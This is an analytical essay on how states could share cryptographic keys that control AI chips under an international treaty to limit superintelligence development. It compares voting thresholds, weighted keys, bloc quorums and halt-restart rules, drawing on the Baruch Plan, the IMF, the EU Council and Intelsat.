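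Even then, the draft allows any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions". These should normally follow sanctions and other peaceful measures, and they can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. The party does not need the Council's prior consent, but the Council reviews the action afterwards. Rivals can therefore attack a great power's data centres even though its veto keeps it from being outvoted.

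MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might accept such an arrangement. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. On this view, a serious enough threat makes old rivalries too dangerous to continue. These examples are all coalitions that formed, so they don't show how often rivals faced a common threat and failed to unite. They also give little support to majority voting, since Stalin fought alongside Britain and the United States without letting them outvote him on the use of the Red Army.

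### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy without a great-power veto over punishment. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and a group of American experts had drawn up a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the financier Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the Commission, took over this plan and made it harsher. His additions included abolishing the Security Council veto in atomic matters.

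Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Baruch told the Commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He stressed that he wanted to remove the veto only for this problem. His main reason was that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for a long debate.

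The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a different plan. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to an American embassy telegram (Smith, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe write that the stocks were to be destroyed within three months, which would have disarmed the United States before any system of control was working. The Australian delegation's cable, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, records that the Soviet side emphasized unanimity at this meeting but did not deal explicitly with the veto. By the end of July, according to a press report (*Atomic Energy*, Papers Past), Gromyko was telling a committee that the Security Council would act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary. Under the Charter, the veto would apply to such action.

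In December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, and the Council never adopted it (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*).

In February 1947, Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the Soviet Union agreed violators should be punished, but only through the Charter's procedure (*Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He objected that dropping unanimity would assume from the start that the great powers themselves might break the rules, and would spread suspicion among them. The American delegate, Warren Austin, welcomed the agreement on punishment and asked whether the Soviet Union would accept enforcement that did not depend on the Security Council alone.

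The Council's voting rules help to explain Gromyko's position. The Council then had eleven members, and important decisions needed seven votes and the agreement of every permanent member, so the Soviet Union could block any punishment alone. Without the veto, and with the seven-vote rule unchanged, blocking one would have taken five refusals. The Soviet Union could count only on its own vote and Poland's, and the December vote had just shown how the others would vote, so it could not have stopped a punishment they agreed on.

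Gromyko accepted that the inspection body could make some of its decisions by majority vote, but the Soviet government still insisted on unanimity for the decision that could hurt it most.

All this fits the claim that great powers will not submit to punishment by majority, but it does not show that the veto issue kept the Soviet Union out. OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history, mentions Soviet unwillingness to give up the veto, but it also records that the Soviet Union justified its abstention by the plan's failure to prohibit the bomb. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one. The Wilson Center account quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail, including growing mistrust, weak support in Washington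 and the Soviet fear of foreign inspectors. The plan would probably have failed even if Baruch had not tried to remove the veto.

American behaviour supports the claim better. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up a formal veto under a plan that would introduce control in stages. An early step was a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States would give up its bombs and its most valuable secrets only later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process, losing little.

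They also think the formal veto probably had no strategic value. If the agreement broke down, the only real sanction was war, and the United States could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. With shared keys to AI hardware, a halt order with enough valid signatures would stop the outvoted state's data centres without anyone having to attack them. A veto over that order matters much more than the one Gromyko defended, so a great power today has more reason to insist on it than the Soviet Union had in 1947.

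### Whose caution counts

Unanimity has a serious drawback for safety, because the approver most tolerant of risk can block any stricter rule. Aarne and Petrie add that the more approvers there are, the more risk the most tolerant one is likely to accept.

Requiring every power to agree favors the most risk-tolerant power if the scheme starts with permissive rules and tightens them later, but favors the most cautious one if it starts with strict rules. Suppose three approvers would accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1%, 2% and 10%. If there are no limits at the start, a limit can pass only when the third approver thinks the danger exceeds 10%. If the scheme begins with a near-total ban, an exemption can pass only when the first approver thinks the danger is below 1%. Any power can block a change to the existing rules, so the most cautious one can keep strict rules in place.

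The original text of MIRI's draft contains a ban, and relaxing it requires both states' consent. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement for chips, in which the first rules allow very little and later updates add exceptions for work that has turned out to be safe.

The most risk-tolerant approver still has to sign the strict rules once, at the beginning. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a major incident has convinced everyone that the danger is real. A treaty negotiated in calmer times would probably start lax and stay lax.

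Strict limits also weaken as algorithms improve, just as a fixed baseline does. Even at the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes, after three years of deadlock a run at the legal limit could do what took 27 times as much computation when the powers signed. Keeping the limit equally strict in practice means lowering it repeatedly, and each reduction needs the consent of the approver most tolerant of risk. MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well, but this makes the agreement harder to police and gives the powers something else to disagree about.

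### Short lists and the states left off them

Each additional approver is another government that has to study a proposal, consult its agencies and sign. Aarne and Petrie see this as a real problem in a field that changes as quickly as AI. MIRI keeps its Council to two members partly because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent.

The draft also lets the technical body make many changes that stand unless a Council member objects. This helps when a government has no objection but is slow or distracted. The rule is hard to implement in hardware, because a chip can count the signatures it receives but cannot distinguish a government's silence from a jammed objection. Each approver could instead instruct its signing office to sign routine updates automatically after, say, seven days, unless its leaders intervene. The chip would still receive a full set of signatures,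 and each government would keep its veto.

But a short list leaves out states whose help the scheme needs. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML makes. TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so a council of only the United States and China would depend on factories in places with no say in its decisions. Smaller states with neither chips nor factories could still host a hidden data centre. MIRI expects a US–China agreement without worldwide enforcement to last only until the next developer catches up, probably within a couple of years.

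The Council could invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information, though they would have no vote. States that joined would also get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face sanctions. For Taiwan, MIRI suggests something like its current nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The incentives to join might well be enough for a state that mainly wants to use AI, but they seem weaker for one that wants to develop it, since the two Council members could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

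Under Aarne and Petrie's suggestion, the smaller states could act together as a collective approver whose signature every rule change would need. This would give them power and a reason to cooperate, but it would also add another veto, and the group would need its own rule for deciding when to sign. A major power with enough friends in the group could then use the group's veto as a second veto of its own.

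### A system that one state can keep running

Any single approver can also veto shutting down the enforcement system, even if the others believe that it has been hacked or that the danger it was built for has passed. A state that benefits from the limits on its rivals would have good reason to use that veto.

An approver that had secretly freed its own chips could also use this veto to block every rule change, keeping the other states bound by limits it had escaped. Aarne and Petrie write that this possibility alone could make the arrangement unacceptable to key states. A great power may demand a veto before joining, then decide that it can't accept its rival having one.

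Expiring rules would help, because a state that refused to agree could then delay the next set of rules but not preserve the old one forever. A right to leave would help less than it seems. MIRI's draft allows a state to withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. But where the limits are built into chips, leaving the treaty doesn't remove the signature check. The departing state would have to get its former partners' signatures to unlock its chips, or else replace the chips.

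Under the single-licence rule, if attackers captured one country's licensing office and cut off its rivals' chips, any other major state could license those chips again. But the rule doesn't help if one approver refuses to lift a limit on training, since a licensed chip must still obey that limit.

Aarne and Petrie's other answer is to give up automatic enforcement. Chips would report what they were being used for, and a state that saw a rival cheating could immediately stop complying without anyone else's signature. They think this kind of agreement would probably be more stable between two powers, because the cheater would have less time to build a lead. But if it collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could use them for forbidden work the same day.

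## The case for weighted keys and majorities in each bloc

Supporters of a low threshold and supporters of a veto for every major power disagree about how many keys an action should need. Others think keys are the wrong thing to count. One key per state gives Luxembourg the same say as China and favours whichever bloc has the most states, however small. A bloc could even gain a key if one of its members split into two countries.

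One remedy is to give keys different weights and require a minimum total weight for each action. Another is to keep the keys equal but require signatures from several blocs, so that a large bloc can't replace other blocs' signatures with more of its own.

### Keys of unequal weight

If the chip checks every signature separately, weighting is easy. The manufacturer stores a weight beside each public key, and the chip adds up the weights for the valid signatures and compares the total with a quota.

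If the chip stores only one public key and the states produce a threshold signature together, a state can hold several shares of the secret. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, objects to this method, which Shamir had proposed, because the most privileged members have to guard the most secret information. In the schemes Simmons prefers, all shares are the same size, and some are worth more only because of their mathematical relation to the others. Tassa later devised a scheme of this general kind. But the extra storage is hardly a burden for a government, and a state with ten shares can keep them in ten places, so that a thief would have to steal from all ten to get the state's full weight.

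The condition on m from the first section still applies, with weights in place of keys. Let W be the total weight and B the weight of the heaviest bloc. A quota q prevents every bloc from acting or blocking alone if

B < q ≤ W − B

Weights can make this easier to satisfy. With equal keys and blocs of 7, 5 and 3, only m = 8 worked. If each key in the bloc of 3 counts twice, the blocs have weights of 7, 5 and 6 out of 18, and any quota from 8 to 11 works.

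They can also make it impossible, for instance if the designers weight the keys by computing power and the bloc of 7 has more than half of it. Weights that match real power fix the unfairness between Luxembourg and China, but they can make the bloc problem worse.

### A quorum from each bloc

Simmons imagines a treaty under which an action needs the consent of two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one. The action cannot go ahead without two Russians, however many Americans agree. Cryptographers call this compartmented secret sharing.

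*Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes a version with two layers. To require a majority in any two of the three blocs, a designer would proceed like this:

1. Choose a master secret S and a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at height S.
2. Pick three other points on the line and assign one to each bloc. Any two points determine the line, and therefore S, but one point reveals nothing about it.
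3. Treat each bloc's point as a secret of its own and split it among the members, so that 4 of the 7, 3 of the 5 or 2 of the 3 can recover it.

The calculations use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve. To require all three blocs, the designer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Recovering S would expose it to whoever did the calculation, so a system meant for repeated use would need threshold signatures with the same two layers. Alternatively, the chip could store the bloc of each public key and count each bloc's signatures separately, which is simpler and leaves a record of who signed.

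A majority in every bloc requires at least 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 signatures, but this rule is far stricter than a simple threshold of m = 9. Under the simple threshold, blocking an action takes seven refusals. The bloc rule gives every bloc a veto, so two refusals in the smallest bloc can block an action even if the other thirteen states sign.

As few as five signatures can give a majority in two blocs, three from the bloc of 5 and two from the bloc of 3. Those five governments could halt the data centres of the bloc of 7 against the wishes of the other ten. Yet ten signatures can fall short of a majority in two blocs if all seven members of the largest bloc sign but only two from the middle one and one from the smallest.

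In return, the designers get better protection against defectors and stolen keys. Under the two-bloc rule, the bloc of 7 needs at least two outside signatures to act or two outside refusals to block, where one is enough at m = 8. The bloc also gains nothing by bringing in friends as its eighth and ninth members, because it still counts as one bloc.

In *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation*, Tassa and Dyn add a cap on how many signatures count from each group. They explain that a minimum from each group keeps weak groups from being left out, while a cap keeps strong groups from dominating. Suppose an action needs six signatures, with at most four counted from any one bloc. No bloc can act alone, but any two blocs can act together. The bloc of 7 still needs two outside signatures to act, or two outside refusals to block an action.

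| Rule | Fewest signatures that can pass | Most signatures that can fail | Fewest refusals that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 8 of 15 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Majority in every bloc | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Majority in any two blocs | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Six signatures, at most four counted from a bloc | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Except for the rule requiring a majority in every bloc, these rules give different results only when a bloc splits its vote. The cap seems the best of the three bloc rules here, because it gives the extra margin without letting five states overrule ten.

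### Why weight differs from power

A state with twice the weight doesn't necessarily have twice the influence, and a state with some weight may have no influence. The usual measure of influence is the Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf published in 1965. Lionel Penrose had reached the same idea in 1946.

Call a coalition winning if its members can pass an action together, and call a member critical if the coalition would stop winning without it. Let Bᵢ be the number of winning coalitions in which member i is critical. The index is that member's share of all the critical positions:

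βᵢ = Bᵢ / (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ)

When three blocs hold 7, 5 and 3 keys and m = 8, the winning coalitions are the three possible pairs and all three blocs together. Both members of each pair are critical, but no bloc is critical when all three agree, because any two would be enough. Each bloc therefore holds two of the six critical positions and has an index of one third, although their shares of the keys are 47%, 33% and 20%.

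At m = 9, the bloc of 7 has three fifths of the power and the other two blocs have one fifth each. At m = 11, the two larger blocs have half each and the smallest has none.

The index can't distinguish a threshold that lets any bloc act alone from one that lets any bloc stop an action. It gives each bloc one third at m = 1 and m = 15 as well, because being able to start or stop an action alone counts as power. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) also uses a measure called efficiency, the probability that a randomly chosen coalition can pass a proposal. With three solid blocs, efficiency is 7/8 at m = 1, 1/2 at m = 8 and 1/8 at m = 15.

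The best-known case of a vote without power comes from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. When it began in 1958, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

Luxembourg could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because all the other weights were even. It therefore had a Banzhaf index of zero, despite holding about 6% of the votes. The index was about 24% for each of the three large states and about 14% each for Belgium and the Netherlands.

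For Council decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal, the treaty also required the twelve votes to come from at least four states. This gave Luxembourg influence that its weighted vote alone did not, because it could be the fourth state alongside France, Germany and Italy.

Designers can find such flaws before anyone signs a treaty. Fifteen keys have only 32,768 possible combinations of signatures, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Designers should also run the check with likely blocs treated as single members, since a state that has influence when everyone votes separately may lose it when the others combine.

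### Penrose's square root

Penrose showed that weights proportional to population would give the citizens of large countries too much influence. He considered the chance that one citizen's vote decides the country's position and the chance that the country's vote decides the outcome among the states.

Suppose each citizen decides by tossing a coin. One vote changes the national result only if the others are evenly split. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* explains that in a country of N voters, the chance of this is proportional to 1/√N. A voter in a country with 100 times the population therefore has a tenth of the chance of deciding that country's position. For all citizens to have equal influence, each country's power among the states should be proportional to √N, which gives the larger country ten times the power.

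China has more than 200 times the population of Singapore. Under Penrose's rule it would have about 15 times the power.

Giving each country a weight of √N does not quite do this, because power also depends on the quota. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) reports that a quota of 61.4% makes the Banzhaf indices in the EU Council match the square-root rule very closely. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) presents this combination of weights and quota, which the EU never adopted, as simple and transparent, with a fairly high chance of passing decisions.

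The rule depends heavily on the assumption that citizens vote independently, like coin tosses. In practice, citizens read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, so national votes are rarely close to even, and large countries don't split as evenly as the calculation assumes. If opinions within each country move together strongly enough, the case for square-root weights weakens and weights closer to population become easier to defend. In a state whose government doesn't ask its citizens about AI policy, a citizen has no chance of deciding the state's position, whatever weight its key carries.

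The step from countries to the council also assumes that states vote independently, which members of a bloc don't. Treating each bloc as one member doesn't solve the problem. For blocs of 7, 5 and 3 states, the rule applied to the number of states would require powers of about 40%, 34% and 26%. No weights or quota can produce that split, because three blocs can divide the Banzhaf index in only four ways: one bloc has everything, two have half each, all three have a third each, or one has three fifths and the others a fifth each.

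### Weights that fall behind

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has used weighted voting longer than any other major institution. Each member has a quota that determines its financial contribution and most of its votes. Members also receive equal shares of the basic votes, which now make up 5.5% of the total.

Important IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, so a state with more than 15% can block them. The United States has 16.5%, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. No other country can block a decision alone, though European members can if enough of them vote together. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) points out that changing the quota formula also needs 85%. The United States can therefore block changes to the voting weights, including its own.

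China produced 3.6% of the world's economic output in 2000 and 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). China has 6.08% of IMF votes. IMF members last agreed to shift quotas among themselves in 2010. The agreement was supposed to take effect in 2012, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, as AFP (2015) reported.

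In *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques calculate that applying the IMF's existing formula to all quotas would cut the American share of votes to 13.99%, below the 15% veto threshold, and raise China's to 13.84%. They reject this as politically impossible, since the states that would lose their veto could use it to stop the reform. They propose a formula that keeps the United States above the threshold and China below it while giving more to other developing economies. A negotiator allocating AI keys could likewise decide who should have a veto and then look for a formula that produces that result.

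Even changes that leave the relative weights alone can stall. In December 2023, the IMF's governors proposed raising every quota by 50%. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and without it, consent from all 58 other remaining members would not have brought the total to the required 85%. In April 2026, the US Treasury secretary repeated a commitment to get the increase through Congress, as Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters. The next month, the IMF published another paper on extending the consent period.

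The World Bank has similar voting rules, but it also lets any shareholder veto a dilution of its own relative share when the bank raises capital. Vestergaard and Wade identify this veto as one reason that reform has been so slow.

A supporter of weighted keys can reply that the IMF has gone on lending, and that China has stayed a member despite its small share. But China also helped to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes, and the Congressional Research Service writes that dissatisfaction with its voting share is widely seen as one motive for doing so. A rival development bank can work alongside existing institutions, but a rival set of AI chips that ignores the shared keys would defeat the purpose of having them, so a scheme for AI would need to update its key weights with much less delay.

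### Counting states and people

The EU Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, has replaced negotiated weights with a double majority for most laws. At least 55% of the states (at least 15) must agree, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Some matters, such as tax, still need unanimity.

New population figures go straight into the calculation, so nobody has to renegotiate the population count when a country grows, which avoids the IMF's worst problem. The population count also prevents many small states from outvoting most of the people, and the count of states prevents a few large ones from passing laws without broad support.

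Under the population requirement alone, a few large states with more than 35% of the population could block a law. The treaty therefore requires a blocking minority to include at least four states, so a law opposed by only three passes whatever their population. This means a law passes either with 15 states that have 65% of the population or with any 24 states.

The designers could adapt this to shared keys by replacing population with computing power. With fifteen states, an action would need nine signatures from states that together hold 65% of the computing power, or any twelve signatures. A single AI power with 60% of the world's data centres could not block an action, and neither could the United States and China together.

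Blocs weaken this protection. Suppose the blocs of 7, 5 and 3 have 60%, 30% and 10% of the computing power. The bloc of 7 has too few states to act alone, but it can block alone, because the other eight states have only 40% of the computing power and its seven members satisfy the four-state minimum. If each bloc always votes together, the arrangement works exactly like m = 9 with equal keys, which gives the bloc of 7 a veto and three fifths of the voting power. A double majority guards well against a few powerful states acting separately, but a powerful state with enough loyal allies can meet the four-state minimum and block.

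### Voting weights in plans for AI

The flexHEG volumes allow for unequal votes but do not specify the weights. The research organisation Forethought has proposed specific figures for a different kind of body, which would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. The plan borrows from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites.

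Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat based each member's votes on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required at least some European support.

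For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%. European governments could therefore delay a decision but not block it permanently, while the United States always needed some allied support. Chips with a reliable clock could lower a quota over time in the same way.

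The extra requirement took away the United States' power to act alone on important matters but left its veto intact. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), labelled a work in progress, gives the United States 52% of the project's equity and allocates votes in proportion to equity. Eight other founding members share 15%: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing. Later members and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but companies get no votes.

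Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can settle them alone. Every other member is then in Luxembourg's position, with votes but no power. This is deliberate. Forethought argues that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, and that limiting their influence makes the plan more acceptable to the United States and less bureaucratic.

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. How much the vote requirement restrains the United States depends on whether equity without votes counts towards the total, which is unsettled. If it counts, the United States, with 52%, is 14.67 percentage points short of two thirds and needs other members' votes. If it doesn't count, and companies buy the whole 23% that carries no votes, the total falls to 77 points and the United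 States holds about 67.5% of it, enough to meet the requirement alone. The only remaining check would then be the agreement of six of the nine founders, a condition that the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out.

The plan doesn't apply these voting weights to its technical controls. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), and decrypting them would take two thirds of the founders, a 6-of-9 threshold with equal keys. Forethought wants these controls to guard against the United States taking over the data centres once AGI exists, and weighting the keys by equity would give the United States the most control over them.

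Equal keys bring back the bloc problem, though. Five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If they vote together, they can't decrypt the model without another founder, but they can stop anyone else from doing so.

### Who draws the blocs

A rule that counts blocs needs a list of them, and governments will fight over the list. Under the two-bloc rule, if every state decided by tossing a coin, a member of the bloc of 3 would change the outcome 25% of the time and a member of the bloc of 7 about 16% of the time. Governments would therefore want to join the smallest bloc that would accept them. The largest bloc would also want its allies there, because if two of the three states in the smallest bloc secretly took instructions from the bloc of 7, that bloc could pass anything alone.

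Some states, such as India, don't fit into any bloc. A treaty could make India its own bloc, which would give one government as much power as an alliance of seven. It could instead group India with the other unaligned states, but they might rarely agree, and if every bloc had to approve, their disagreements would stop everyone else.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, groups states by interest instead of by alliance. Its governing council has separate groups for major consumers of the minerals, investors in seabed mining, exporters and others. Substantive decisions that go to a vote need two thirds of the council, and a majority in any one group can defeat them. An AI treaty could similarly separate states with large data centres, states that make chips or chipmaking machines, and states with neither. Taiwan and the Netherlands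 would then have a say because the scheme depends on their factories.

Grouping states by interest is easier to justify than a list of friends and enemies, but it may not restrain an alliance. The United States and China would both be in the group with large data centres. An alliance with a majority in all three groups could pass any measure, so alliances would have a reason to spread their members across the groups. The United States also did not join the Seabed Authority, and *lit review of some international organisations*, an informal research note, suggests that this was because the Authority lacked weighted voting.

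Alliances also shift after the treaty is signed. A government may change sides after an election or a coup while the chip still counts it in its old bloc. If the chip stores a list of each bloc's members, the states have to authorize a new list. If the rule is built into secret shares, they have to issue new shares and make sure nobody can use the old ones. In either case, a bloc that benefits from the old grouping has a reason to refuse.

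A change inside one bloc can also transfer power to another. *Voting in the European Union* describes a parliament in which the break-up of one party raises the largest party's Banzhaf index from 50% to 100%, so the remaining parties lose all their influence even though they keep their seats.

One reply is to make the list expire. For example, the chips could return to equal keys and m = 8 after five years unless the states agreed on new blocs. This keeps an old list from lasting forever, but a bloc that would do better with equal keys could refuse every new list and wait. Another reply is to start with an interim agreement, as Intelsat did. Its 1964 rules required members to negotiate permanent ones, which capped the American share at 40% from 1973. The United States had accepted this in advance because it cared most about the early decisions and expected its lead to shrink. Forethought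 notes that the United States may be less willing to accept similar terms for AI if it expects its lead to grow.

### Votes in return for chips

Weighting keys by computing power would give the most votes to the states that the enforcement system is meant to limit. Those states have an obvious reason to favour it, and the scheme needs them as members. But if states gain votes by building data centres, the state with the fastest-growing AI programme would also gain the most power to loosen the rules on AI programmes. Other states would then have to build more data centres just to keep their share of the vote, so a treaty meant to slow the AI race would add to the pressure to speed up.

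Freezing the weights at signature removes this incentive. It also locks in the states' ranking on that day, which the IMF's experience suggests would be hard to change later.

Defenders can point out that weighted votes reward honesty as well as size, because a state gets votes for a data centre only if it declares the chips and accepts the signature check. This may help with small undeclared sites. It seems unlikely to persuade a government with a serious secret programme, which would be worth much more to it than a few extra votes.

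Designers could also make the weights rise more slowly than computing power. The IMF's formula does something similar by raising each country's result to the power 0.95, and Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques propose 0.903. If one state has 100 times the computing power of another, an exponent of 0.95 gives it about 79 times the weight, 0.903 gives it 64 times, and a square root gives it 10 times. A square root would reduce the reward for expansion, since a state would have to quadruple its computing power to double its weight.

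A ceiling like Intelsat's 40% would limit the largest state. It would have to apply to blocs as well, because once at its limit, that state could still gain votes by building data centres in allied countries. The treaty would then need to list which states were allied with each other.

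## The case for a different threshold for each action

Supporters of a low threshold are mostly thinking of halt orders, while supporters of a great-power veto mostly fear rules aimed at their own chips. Both could be right about the action that worries them. A state might reasonably want halting a suspicious data centre to require five of fifteen keys, and shutting down the enforcement system to require twelve. The fourth answer is therefore to set a separate threshold and time limit for each action.

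The hardware is not an obstacle, because Petrie and Aarne's design already allows different approvals for different kinds of update. Approval could also depend on other conditions, possibly including a date. The chip would need only a short list of actions, with the signatures each one requires and how long it stays in force. Choosing the thresholds is harder, because they constrain one another.

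### Designs with more than one threshold

In the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, the central organization would impose harsher penalties for more serious violations. It would cut off a minor offender from the most advanced AI models, a more serious one from all advanced models, and the worst from some of its general computing power. Harsher penalties would require support from a larger share of members.

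This protects members from excessive punishment, but makes the worst offences the hardest to punish. Suppose the three penalties need 5, 8 and 12 votes from the fifteen states in blocs of 7, 5 and 3. If the bloc of 7 breaks the rules, the other two blocs can impose the first two penalties on it but not the third. They could still use the strategy's off-switch, which needs only about 30% of members. Five states could therefore turn off a data centre completely, although it would take twelve to reduce its owner's access to computing power. The strategy also doesn't specify how many states it would take to turn the data centre back on.

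Aarne and Petrie's basic design for chip rules also has several thresholds. With five approvers and extensions by majority, it would take all five signatures to change the rules and three to extend them. If three approvers refused an extension, the rules would lapse and the chips would lock down.

Each update also sets its own lifetime. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the first versions, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly. Lifetimes could lengthen as the firmware becomes stable, and shorten again if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent revision. An expiry date also limits how long a state could cheat by quietly keeping the old firmware on its own chips while everyone else installed a stricter version.

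Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules could become more permissive but never stricter. Making updates optional would create one, since owners would install only the updates that gave them new options. Nobody would have to fear an abusive new rule, because no number of signatures could impose one. But they think a ratchet is often unsuitable, since states may want to start with loose rules and tighten them if evidence of a danger grows.

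*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would let the Director-General of its technical body act alone in an emergency. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would last thirty days. Extending it would require the approval of the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

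The emergency clause doesn't require the change to make the rules stricter. If a Director-General raised the training limit for thirty days, any model trained in that time, including a dangerous one, would still exist on day 31. The draft estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 16,000 of them could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ in thirty days, about forty times the legal limit. A shared key scheme that copied this power should restrict it to tightening, because a limit tightened by mistake would end when it expired.

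The technical body could also pause a training run until it considered the run safe. A state that discovered a run above the legal limit would have to halt it, and the run could resume only with the technical body's approval. Because one body would control both stopping and restarting, it could not easily contradict itself, whereas when fifteen states share the keys, different groups can give opposite orders.

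### Halting and restarting

Suppose any h of the n keys can halt a data centre and any r can restart it. A halt and a restart could both be valid on the same day, signed by two groups with no member in common. Some chips might receive the halt first and others the restart, leaving the data centre half on and half off. Two separate groups need h + r keys between them, so this cannot happen if

h + r > n

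With fifteen keys and h = 5, r must be at least 11.

The condition assumes that no state signs both orders. A small country that depends on both the United States and China might sign a halt to please one and a restart to please the other, or a thief might use its key. When h + r is larger than n, any group that can halt and any group that can restart have at least h + r − n members in common. If f states are willing to sign both orders, that overlap must be larger than f, which means

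h + r > n + f

With h = 5 and f = 4, r has to be 15, so every state has a veto over restarting the hardware. With h = 5 and f = 5, no value of r is high enough.

| Keys needed to halt | Keys needed to restart if no state signs both | If two states might sign both | If four states might sign both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15 | Impossible |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
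| 12 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

A restart fails if n − r + 1 states refuse to sign it. When h + r > n, this number is at most h, so any group large enough to halt a data centre can also keep it halted. A halt that is easy to order therefore tends to last. In the three-bloc example with h = 5 and r = 11, the bloc of 5 can halt data centres belonging to the bloc of 7 and then prevent their restart, whatever the other ten states want.

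A state that signs a halt in March and a restart in May has only changed its mind, perhaps because inspectors found nothing. The condition applies to orders that are valid at the same time, so each order needs a date or serial number that lets the chip match it to a decision. Aarne and Petrie's idea of keeping each signing key in a processor that cannot sign conflicting versions would help here too. If it worked, f would be zero and r could stay at 11.

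The designers could also avoid the condition by ranking the orders, but they would have to decide which group should prevail. If a halt always overrides a restart, five states can keep the hardware off by repeating their order. If a restart overrides a halt and takes eight signatures, the five can only delay the project until eight others sign a restart. That may be a good use of a halt order, but any eight states can then shield a dangerous project.

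Blocs make double signing more dangerous because their members might do it together. Suppose the designers want to tolerate f double-signers and also prevent any f states from blocking either order by refusing to sign. Both thresholds must then be at most n − f, so their sum is at most 2n − 2f. The sum must also be larger than n + f, and both can be true only if

n > 3f

The same limit applies to computer networks in which some machines may send false messages. With fifteen keys, f can be at most 4. Restarting can then take at most eleven signatures, and the two thresholds must add up to at least twenty, so halting must take at least nine. If the states form only three blocs, the largest holds at least a third of the keys, so no pair of thresholds can protect against it in both ways.

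The condition also applies to Aarne and Petrie's extensions, where the conflicting orders are a stricter new rule and an extension of the old one. All n approvers must sign the new rule. If e of them can extend the old one, n + e must be larger than n + f, so e must be larger than f, the number of approvers that might cheat. With five approvers, requiring a majority of three to extend the old rule protects against two cheats.

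### Other ways to free halted hardware

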